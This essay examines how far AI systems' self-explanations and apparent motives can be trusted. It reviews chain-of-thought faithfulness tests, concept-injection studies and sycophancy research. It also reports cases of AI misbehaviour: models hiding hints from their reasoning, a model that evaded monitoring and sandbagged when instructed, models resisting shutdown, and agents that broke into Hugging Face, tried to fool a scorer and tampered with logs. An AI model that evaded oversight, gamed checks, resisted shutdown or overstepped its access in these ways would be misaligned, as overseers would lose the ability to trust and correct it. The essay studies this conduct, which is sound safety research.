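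Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts missing from human games. The concepts had no names, so the researchers chose positions that illustrated each one and showed four grandmasters how AlphaZero would play them. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind, which is evidence that the concepts were real. A thought log could also use examples to record concepts that have no names. Chalmers suggests that such a log may need new notation for contents that our sentences cannot express.

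## What a system says about its own reasons

Someone who wants to know why the household assistant heated an empty dining room can also ask it. Its answer about the dinner guests may be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the assistant came to give it.

### Four kinds of self-explanation

Suppose that before switching on the heater, the assistant wrote that the guests arrive at eight and the room takes two hours to warm up, so it should start at six. Researchers call the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action its chain of thought. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can be part of its reasoning. An engineer could check this by changing "eight" to "nine" in the notes. If the assistant then waited until seven, the notes helped to determine what it did.

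The assistant gave the host its report after the heater was already on, so the report can't have influenced the decision. The report may draw on the notes, on whatever else the assistant can still read, or only on the host's question.

Sometimes the state that a report describes also caused the report. In that case, if the assistant had been worrying about a damp tablecloth instead, it would have mentioned the tablecloth. But a report can also be a plausible story learned from human writing. People have often written about warming rooms for guests, so a model trained on their writing could say it warmed the room for the guests even if they had nothing to do with its decision.

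One explanation can belong to several of these kinds. A report made after an action may come from the relevant state, from a learned story or from both, and the words could be the same in each case. A learned story may also happen to be true. Text that comes before an action can be a story too, if the model would have acted the same way without it.

### People who misreport their choices

People also tell plausible stories about themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

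In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the memorised words raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

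Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice. This gives the right answer only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Their best evidence is that people who had only read descriptions of some of the experiments predicted much the same influences that the participants reported. The participants could therefore have based their reports on common knowledge, without any special access to their own minds.

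The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and position may have been only one of several causes.

The main philosophical criticism is that the study tested the wrong thing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, while the shoppers failed to report what caused that process. Suppose a shopper says she chose the last pair because it felt softest. Perhaps its position made it seem softest, and she chose it for that reason. She would be right about her reason but wrong about why she had it. This criticism fairly limits what the study shows about introspection, but her answer is still an incomplete explanation, because she would probably have given the same reason for a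 different pair if the researchers had rearranged them.

### Adding in one way and describing another

A language model can misdescribe how it did even simple arithmetic. In 2025, researchers traced the steps inside a model as it added two numbers. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the last digits and carrying the one, but it had computed the answer differently.

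A system can add without carrying. To find 47 + 38, for example, it could estimate that the total lies between 80 and 89, and separately work out that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 must end in 5. Only 85 fits both results.

The schoolbook explanation is what one would expect from a model trained on many human explanations of addition. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) mentions such failures to describe calculations as one reason not to assume that models' self-reports are accurate. Like the shoppers, the model gave a sensible account of how someone might reach the answer. An observer who knew only that the sum was correct would have had no reason to doubt that account.

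### Hints that changed the answer

A chain of thought might be more trustworthy than a later report, since the model writes it before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, to see whether those chains mention what influenced the answer.

Researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different option from the one it chose, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours that option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent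 of the time.

Young repeated the test on twelve models that anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate depended on the hint and on the model, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Larger models did not do consistently better.

| What the hint said | Switches in which the model acknowledged it |
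|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Young also searched for words connected with the hint. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may leave it out simply because nobody asked what had influenced them. Either way, someone who reads only the answer would not learn about the hint.

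The rates depend a good deal on how researchers measure them. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8 per cent of cases, nearly twice the earlier figure. His hints were more explicit than those in the Anthropic study, and he used a different language model to judge the transcripts. In a third test, Chua and Evans (2025) reported 59 per cent in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without this reasoning training.

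The choice of judge may explain much of the difference. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a thirty-model replication from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares two judges on the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts. The older judge, Claude 3 Opus, found about as few acknowledgements as Chen and colleagues had, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found far more. Nobody has the correct labels to show which judge is right.

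The replication also found that every Claude model it tested still followed the hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. This contradicts Anthropic's claim, made in several system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models), that these tests no longer worked because newer models hardly used the hints.

All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference arose because models sometimes correct a wrong answer on a second try without any hint. Removing such questions reduced the difference to 19 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often but rarely mentioned them. But outsiders see only a summary of these models' reasoning, so some hints may appear in the full chain of thought but not in the summary.

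Hints are an artificial test, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems on ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also when asked whether it is shorter, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments probably supports an answer the model was going to give anyway.

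### What an omission means

A chain of thought that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the rest of it may still be true. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make this objection to the hint tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. The small models they studied left out the hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer.

They then replaced these chains of thought with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many of their settings, this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, and in one it changed about 60 per cent. In those cases the text had affected the answer, even though it omitted the hint. They also showed that a hint can influence the answer through text that never mentions it. For example, a professor's opinion may lead a model to write only arguments for option A, and those arguments may then lead it to choose A. The written reasoning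 is part of the cause, but a reader would not learn from it why the arguments were one-sided.

Their other argument is less convincing. They had each model answer repeatedly and counted how often at least one of its chains of thought mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90 per cent after sixteen attempts. But if each attempt has only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen does so is

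1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

This supports the paper's claim that the models can mention the hint, but it is little help to someone who has a single chain of thought and wants to know what influenced that answer. Extra attempts made little difference for the hints hidden in data or marked with black squares.

### Reasoning that needs to be written down

If a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, some of that reasoning has to appear in what it writes. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested this idea in 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, first reproduced Anthropic's low result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then gave models mathematical questions they could not solve and clues to the answers, some of which took several steps of calculation to use. When the models could not use a clue without written reasoning, METR found at most three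 cases in 21,272 in which a model neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is more lenient than Anthropic's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. It would pass METR's test because it shows the calculation, although it has invented where the calculation came from. METR's standard is good enough for detecting what a model is doing, but a model can meet it while giving a false reason. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably.

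METR then built a detector, a second language model that read the chain of thought and judged whether the first model had used a clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others. Even with this accuracy, most flags would be wrong if clue use were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would flag about 38 runs wrongly for each one it flagged correctly.

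*LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, a 2026 test of newer models, found the same contrast between easy and complex hints. Every model sometimes followed an easy hint without saying so, GPT-5.5 most often. With complex hints, this almost never happened. Some models may have ignored the complex hints because they could not decode them, so the result does not show that models generally disclose their reasons.

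### Monitoring in September 2026

Companies monitor chains of thought for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

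These results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI also reports that, without such instructions, Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The company has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit METR's results. But OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and that people will need ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought.

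The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card released with Astra as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the model's control over its chain of thought rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. It also says that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that makes its internal processing harder to read. If this technique lets the model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything, fewer tasks will require written working, so METR's reassuring result will apply to fewer tasks.

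Researchers at OpenAI had foreseen the problem. Several of them co-wrote a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Monitoring still catches problems, and OpenAI continues to use it on Astra. But when a model has more control over what it writes, a chain of thought that shows nothing suspicious is weaker evidence that the model has done nothing wrong.

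### Asking about a planted thought

To test directly whether a model's internal state causes its report, researchers can change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey, of Anthropic, did this by adding patterns to a model's internal activity, a method he calls concept injection. To get a pattern for text in capitals, for example, he recorded the model's activity on such text and subtracted its activity on a control text. He then told the model that someone might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

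Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything from which it could have inferred this. At the best injection strength and location, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. They also added details that Lindsey could not verify and that the models may have made up, such as that the thought stood out unnaturally.

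For Lindsey, a correct report counts as introspection only if it depends on the state it describes and the model did not work it out by reading its own earlier words. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it. If an experimenter pushes a model towards the word "love" while asking what it is thinking about, the model may answer "love" without having recognised anything about itself. Lindsey's yes-or-no question gives indirect evidence of such recognition, but he says he has not shown it directly.

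In another of his experiments, which is closer to the question of reasons, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model said the word had been an accident. When they also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it said it had meant to write the word. Its report about its intention therefore depended partly on its internal state. But the researchers had planted that state and inserted the word themselves, so the intention the model claimed had not produced the word.

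Others have reproduced the basic effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found it in the open model Qwen-32B. But *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that open models often notice that something is unusual without being able to say what, and then guess a common word. The results were very sensitive to the wording of the question, and the researchers have revised their interpretation of one control. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models use different circuits to detect a concept and to identify it.

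Some of the apparent successes have a simpler explanation. Adding a pattern to a model's activity can make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Suppose an injection raises the model's score for "yes" over "no" by 3 when it is asked whether it detects a thought, and also by 3 when it is asked whether humans can breathe underwater. The first increase is then not evidence that the model detected anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) attributed its models' yes-or-no answers to this bias, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same in the small model Llama-3.1-8B. A bias toward "yes" does not explain how Opus 4.1 could name the concept, and Lindsey also checked that the models did not report thoughts when he had injected none.

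*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the deeper doubt that even a model which detects injections accurately may only be sensitive to irregularities, much as a person can notice a strange noise without knowing that it comes from inside her own ear. Training can improve detection a great deal, and one Qwen model reached 95.5 per cent with no false alarms. But training may give a model a new mechanism for this one task and show little about what the model could do before. Noticing a planted concept is also much easier than reporting why one acted.

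### Checking the assistant's answer

The assistant's remark about the guests gives the host a hypothesis to test. If the remark repeats notes the assistant used in deciding, it may also describe part of the cause. It does not prove that the guests were the reason. Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it applies here too, since the assistant could have known about the dinner and still heated the room out of a Saturday habit.

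The host could start with Nisbett and Wilson's comparison, describing the evening to a different system and asking why an assistant might have heated the room. If that system also mentions the guests, the assistant's answer may still be true, but the assistant could have given it without knowing anything about its own workings. A less obvious answer, such as that the assistant had misread the date of the dinner, would be more informative if it turned out to be right.

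The host could then test the explanation by moving the dinner to nine. If the assistant waits until seven to turn on the heater, this supports its explanation. An engineer could also delete any mention of the guests from the assistant's notes, or look for a representation of them in its internal activity. Even a report that depends on an internal state may describe a different state from the one that guided the action, as when the model studied by Gurnee and colleagues misreported the length of its own lines. The host should therefore give more weight to when the heater comes on than to whether the assistant repeats its explanation.

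## Testing rival explanations of what AI systems did

Moving the dinner to nine is a good test because concern for the guests and a Saturday habit would make the heater come on at different times. Researchers use the same method when a real system does something alarming. *Model Incrimination* (2026) points out that alarming behaviour does not by itself show that a model has bad aims, because a confused model may behave the same way.

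### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a message that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that, of the thirteen models Palisade tested, the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

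A functional description is that these models work around whatever interrupts an unfinished task. At least two intentional explanations are also possible: a model might want to go on existing, or it might want to do what the user asked but be unsure whether the user cares more about the maths or the shutdown.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared these two intentional explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version. They counted the model as complying only if it ran the command immediately after the shutdown message.

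| Version of the test | If the model wants to survive | If it is unsure what comes first | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It resists | It often resists | 7% |
| The user warns it and tells it to allow the shutdown | It still resists | It resists less | 84% |
| The user says that shutdown comes before everything else | It still resists | It complies | 100% |
| The user adds that a newer model will replace it | It resists more | It complies | 100% |
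| The shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | It still resists | It complies | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. These results fit uncertainty about the instructions much better than a strong desire to survive. They do not show that the models would never resist, because a model that resisted in 0.3 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never resisting in 1,000 runs.

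The model's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. When Gemini ignored the warning and did not comply, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or save its work. In 89 per cent of those runs, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The researchers compare this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well think the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game.

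The measure of compliance also made resistance look more common than it was. In many of the original version's runs that counted as failures, the model submitted answers early or saved results rather than sabotaging the shutdown. Sometimes it ran no command because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown. In the third version, the researchers therefore told the model that shutdown took priority and that it should keep running the command. We cannot tell how much each change contributed to the rise in compliance from 84 to 100 per cent.

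The version in which a newer model replaces Gemini is weaker evidence against a survival drive than it seems. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle has no reason to fear replacement, however much it wants to survive. A clear instruction could also override a mild wish to survive. Google DeepMind's researchers accept both points. They do not rule out a survival drive, but conclude that behaviour in this test depends too much on wording to be good evidence of one.

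### Confusion or determination to finish

Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a survival drive. It agreed with the DeepMind researchers that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. But it denied that clear instructions always removed the resistance, because some models in its tests still resisted after being told that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions.

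Grok 4's results help to distinguish a drive to complete tasks from confusion about instructions. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. When Palisade specified that the model should accept the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent. Confusion is a poor explanation of that figure, because Palisade had already told the model which mattered more. The figure fell to 2 per cent only when Palisade said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Grok 4 seems to have had a strong tendency to finish the task, which a sufficiently forceful instruction could override.

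Thorstad warns against drawing large conclusions from this. The test involved one kind of task in which resistance did no harm, and most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. The DeepMind researchers also found that Palisade's clarified instructions were less effective than theirs in their own test. But they did not test Grok 4, so their results cannot show that better wording would have removed its resistance too.

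A reader of the DeepMind post objected that confusion was irrelevant. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot achieve the goal once someone turns it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. On this view, the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but gave higher priority to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that wanting to finish a particular task is much less worrying than wanting to survive in general, because a user can remove the first desire by giving different instructions. The reader thought this difference was less important, since a model could work out again with each new task that staying on is useful.

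They disagreed mainly about how far people can control a model's goals by telling it what they want. Another commenter suggested testing this by training a goal into a model, instead of stating it in the instructions, and seeing whether the model resists shutdown. If it still obeys a clear instruction, that would support the less worrying reading. Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so it won't necessarily pursue survival just because survival would serve one of them.

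Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California later tested whether models would protect other models, found that they did, and offered several explanations. The models may have been repeating patterns in human writing, avoiding harm to others in general, or showing something like solidarity with other AI systems. They protected other models more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. All of these explanations predict that result, so it does not help to choose between them. Replacing the threatened model with a person about to lose her job would be more informative, because a general aversion to harm predicts that the models would protect her too, while solidarity among AI systems does not.

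### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In the shutdown tests, researchers could repeat the same situation as often as they liked. A one-time event involving hundreds of agents is harder to explain. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

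Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring program decided whether to accept an answer, rather than to steal the answers to the test, which was the obvious explanation.

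These motives predict different uses of time. Agents that lacked answers would put most of their effort into finding them and lose interest once they had a way around the problems, while agents struggling to get past the scorer would carry on. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, but that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats and even tried to tamper with logs. By then, knowing how the scorer checked answers would probably have been more useful to them than stolen answers.

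This is good evidence about what the agents were trying to do at that stage, but it does not show why they wanted to understand the scorer. They presumably did not care about the scorer for its own sake. They might have wanted high scores, or to complete the task OpenAI had set them. However, Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) says some of the problems were impossible. A functional description could also account for much of what happened. If training had rewarded agents whenever a scorer accepted their answers, they might have learned to keep trying whatever could get an answer accepted.

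Some of the agents' behaviour does not fit a simple desire for a high individual score. Mother Jones describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own test. This suggests that it cared about the group's success or tended to do what other agents told it. To test which, the other agents could be made to request something that would plainly harm the group, which the agent would refuse if it cared about the group's success but do if it merely followed instructions. At least one agent declined to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious, so no single motive explains every agent's behaviour.

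noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so a transcript does not always show what an agent did or thought. There were also far too many records for people to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, although they found such agents unreliable at this kind of work. They did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Greenblatt had no strong reason to think it would sabotage the investigation.

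OpenAI could check the proposed motive more directly by repeating the test in a properly isolated copy of the environment, giving some groups of agents a full description of the scorer and others the correct answers. The description should do more to stop the agents looking for information elsewhere if they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and the answers should do more if they mainly wanted the answers. If neither made much difference, the investigators would have to look for another explanation, such as agents continuing because the rest of the group did.

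### Agreeing and pleasing

Language models often agree with users or flatter them, whether or not this is justified, which researchers call sycophancy. It may be a trained tendency, since developers use people's ratings of answers in training and people often like answers that agree with them. The same training could also have produced a wish to please, in which case the model works out what the user would like to hear and says it.

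Most ordinary examples fit both explanations. If a user says that her business plan is excellent and the model agrees, we cannot tell whether it was responding to her opinion or to her hopes. We can distinguish between the explanations only when agreeing would not please her.

| What the user says | What she hopes to hear | A tendency to agree predicts | A wish to please predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
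| Her plan is excellent | That it is | Agreement | Agreement |
| The story she spent years on is worthless | That it is not | Agreement | Disagreement |
| Her proof is correct, though she loves it when people find mistakes | A mistake | Agreement | Disagreement |

The experimenter has to convey the user's hopes indirectly. If the user asks the model to contradict her, it may do so because it is following instructions. A better approach is for her to mention, some time before she presents her proof, how much she enjoyed a meeting where a colleague found an error in her work.

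Suppose a model disagrees in eight out of ten conversations where the user hopes for disagreement. If a wish to please gives disagreement a probability of 0.8 each time, and a tendency to agree gives it 0.1, the results favour the wish to please by

(0.8 / 0.1)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.9)² ≈ 830,000 to 1

These odds apply only to the two hypotheses as stated. Training might also have taught the model a second habit, such as reassuring people who criticise themselves. The experimenter would therefore need to test many kinds of clue and many ways of pleasing people, so that no single rule covered all the cases, as Bennett's unity condition requires. She could also look inside the model for a representation of what the user hopes to hear, and change that representation to see whether the answer changes.

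*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, if a user mentions that she stopped trusting a friend who praised everything, a model whose goal is to please her should praise her less.

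Smith and colleagues think that developers can probably deal with sycophancy by measuring how often it occurs and adjusting the training. This should work if a model simply tends to agree, but it is less certain to work if the model wants to please, because it might also try to please its testers. If it recognised a test for flattery, it could stop flattering until the test was over.

### Several motives at once

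The examples so far mostly compare one motive with another, but a model may act for several reasons at once. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues studied such a case in *Why Did My Model Do That?* by asking the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking money from investors. The company's files showed that its main client, in Myanmar, was using its product for mass surveillance. The model added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

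The researchers then removed possible reasons for the warnings from the files. Removing the ethical content reduced the warning rate from 65 to 35 per cent. Removing either the legal concerns or the risk to investors had about a third of that effect. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several of these reasons together.

Testing reasons one at a time can miss some of them. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it noticeably reduced the warnings once the researchers had removed several other reasons. We would expect this if the other reasons were already enough for the model to act. Similarly, if rain and a bad knee are each enough to keep a man at home, he will stay at home on a dry day even though rain matters to him.

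Whether the model added a warning also depended on who would receive the email. It added one in 88 per cent of runs when writing to the company's board, 29 per cent when writing to a reporter, 23 per cent to a regulator and 11 per cent to landlords. If the ethics of surveillance were the only factor, the model should have warned the regulator often. The researchers concluded that it also mattered whether the recipient had money at stake.

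When the model explained itself, it endorsed many of these motives at once. The ethical content had the largest effect, but the model mentioned another reason more often, so an investigator who counted the stated reasons would have ranked them wrongly. Her experiments could also mislead her, since removing a paragraph about surveillance may make the company seem less likely to face a lawsuit too. Singh and colleagues raise this problem and recommend comparing the results of several methods.

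### Role-play and shifting beliefs

All these tests assume that changing the situation does not affect the model's other beliefs and aims. Smith and colleagues argue that this is often false. In one test of honesty, researchers told models to act as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. In the scenario, only the agent knew that there had been an incident, and the president asked whether the documents were safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, and described its ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. The test would count this as a lie, but the reply reads more like fiction, where saying something false is not an attempt to deceive.

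Smith and colleagues looked for evidence that models recognise such prompts as artificial. When they asked several models whether they would expect to see the prompts in ordinary use, most found them much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini often guessed that an AI researcher had written them. It also nearly always dropped the character when told to stop role-playing. But asking a model whether a scene is realistic may lead it to consider this for the first time, so these answers do not prove that it had recognised the fiction earlier.

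In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and this time it was very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so it did not seem to be just following an instruction to stay in character. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a researcher would be mistaken to record "I am Qwen" as a lie just because the model had called itself Gemini in another conversation.

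This makes intentional explanation harder for language models than for animals. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. She may not know a language model's beliefs or its desires, so she faces the commuter's umbrella problem with less to go on. In an ordinary conversation the model also only produces words, so she has no other behaviour to help her tell which of two contradictory statements it believes.

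One reply is to attribute beliefs to a model within a particular conversation, not to the model in general. The attribution "It takes itself to be Qwen here" can predict what the model will say next, even if it would say something else tomorrow. Such attributions work well for forecasting a single conversation but are less useful to a company that wants to know how a model will behave across millions of them.

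Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that use tools, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. They warn that an agent's actions in a realistic setting also have more possible explanations. Role-play is one possible explanation, and researchers can test it. If an agent resists shutdown because it thinks it is playing a game, it should stop resisting when it has convincing evidence that the situation is real. An agent that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage whether or not it thinks it is playing a part, but knowing that it was role-playing would help people prevent the next attack.

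### The chimpanzees who learned to sign

In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and others compared claims that AI systems scheme with research from the 1970s on whether apes could learn language. Researchers who taught chimpanzees to sign reported remarkable conversations with them. In the best-known story, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or signed separately about the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim's teachers had prompted much of his signing.

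Summerfield and his co-authors think research on scheming risks the same mistakes, because researchers are too ready to describe models in human terms, rely too much on striking anecdotes, and often lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. The story of a model that blackmails an executive is memorable, like the story of the swan, but without a suitable comparison it does not show why the model acted as it did.

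People see intentions too easily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall an experiment in which viewers described moving triangles and circles as chasing and fearing one another. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, credited it with understanding it did not have. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but persists with today's language models. Freire and colleagues answer that a more convincing performance could produce a stronger illusion. They are right that persistence alone proves little, so researchers have good reason to use experiments that could show the intentional explanation is wrong.

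UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* records two criticisms of research on alarming AI behaviour. The first is that researchers find such behaviour by looking for it, so nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use. The second is that much of it has an innocent explanation. The institute, a government body, responds by studying which features of a situation affect what models do. Palisade answered the first criticism by saying that it found shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt. It agreed that outsiders could not have known this, and that showing a behaviour is possible does not explain when or why it happens.

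Unlike the researchers who taught chimpanzees such as Washoe, AI researchers can run the same model a thousand times and change one sentence between runs. The DeepMind shutdown tests and the work of Singh and colleagues are much closer to controlled experiments than to anecdotes. The criticism about contrived situations applies less to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, not trying to provoke an attack on another company. But the criticism that people over-interpret what they see still applies, and the agents' motives remain in doubt.

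Over-attribution can be defended as a precaution. Freire and colleagues describe a theory that people evolved to see agents everywhere because mistaking a bush for a predator is less harmful than mistaking a predator for a bush. Similarly, a company may be wise to restrict a model that might be scheming before anyone is sure. That risk is a reason to act carefully and investigate, but it isn't evidence that the model is scheming. If the model was only confused, the company will also need to fix the instructions, or the same thing may happen with the next model.

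### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Rohin Shah, who suggested the DeepMind shutdown study, has raised a more basic objection to relying on the intentional stance. Many arguments about the dangers of AI predict that a system will do something new after its release, usually on the grounds that it is an agent with the wrong goal. But suppose that calling it such an agent means only that attributing this goal to it has predicted its behaviour well so far. Shah asks why the attribution should keep predicting well in a situation unlike any observed so far, especially one that ends in catastrophe.

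The same objection applies to reassuring explanations. Gemini's 1,000 compliant runs could mean that it accepts shutdown whenever the instructions are clear, or that it accepts shutdown unless the threat seems real and resistance is likely to succeed. Both hypotheses predict compliance in this test, so another 1,000 runs would not help us choose between them.

A defender of the intentional stance can require an attribution to predict behaviour in new situations as well as old ones. This clarifies what it means to say a system has a goal, but we still cannot know in advance which attributions will meet the requirement. With people, we have some reason to expect familiar attributions to keep working, because other people have brains like ours and grew up in similar ways. We cannot assume such similarities in a neural network. Shah therefore thinks arguments about risk need other evidence, such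 as details of how the system works, trends across many systems, or knowledge of what kinds of solution a training procedure tends to find.

Evidence about mechanism could help distinguish the two hypotheses about Gemini. If researchers found that its decision to comply depended on an internal representation of which instruction came first, and that the same representation guided its choices in many unrelated tasks, they would have some reason to expect it to comply in a new task too. If the decision depended instead on a representation of the situation as a puzzle, they should be much less confident about what it would do when the situation looked real. In either case, an experiment would have to show that changing the representation changed the decision, since a model can contain information that it does not use.

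A system's training history can provide similar evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned changes address the cause. If the Hugging Face attack came from training that rewarded agents for any answer a scorer accepted, similarly trained agents should look for weaknesses in other scorers, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. Developers could check this before releasing the agents.
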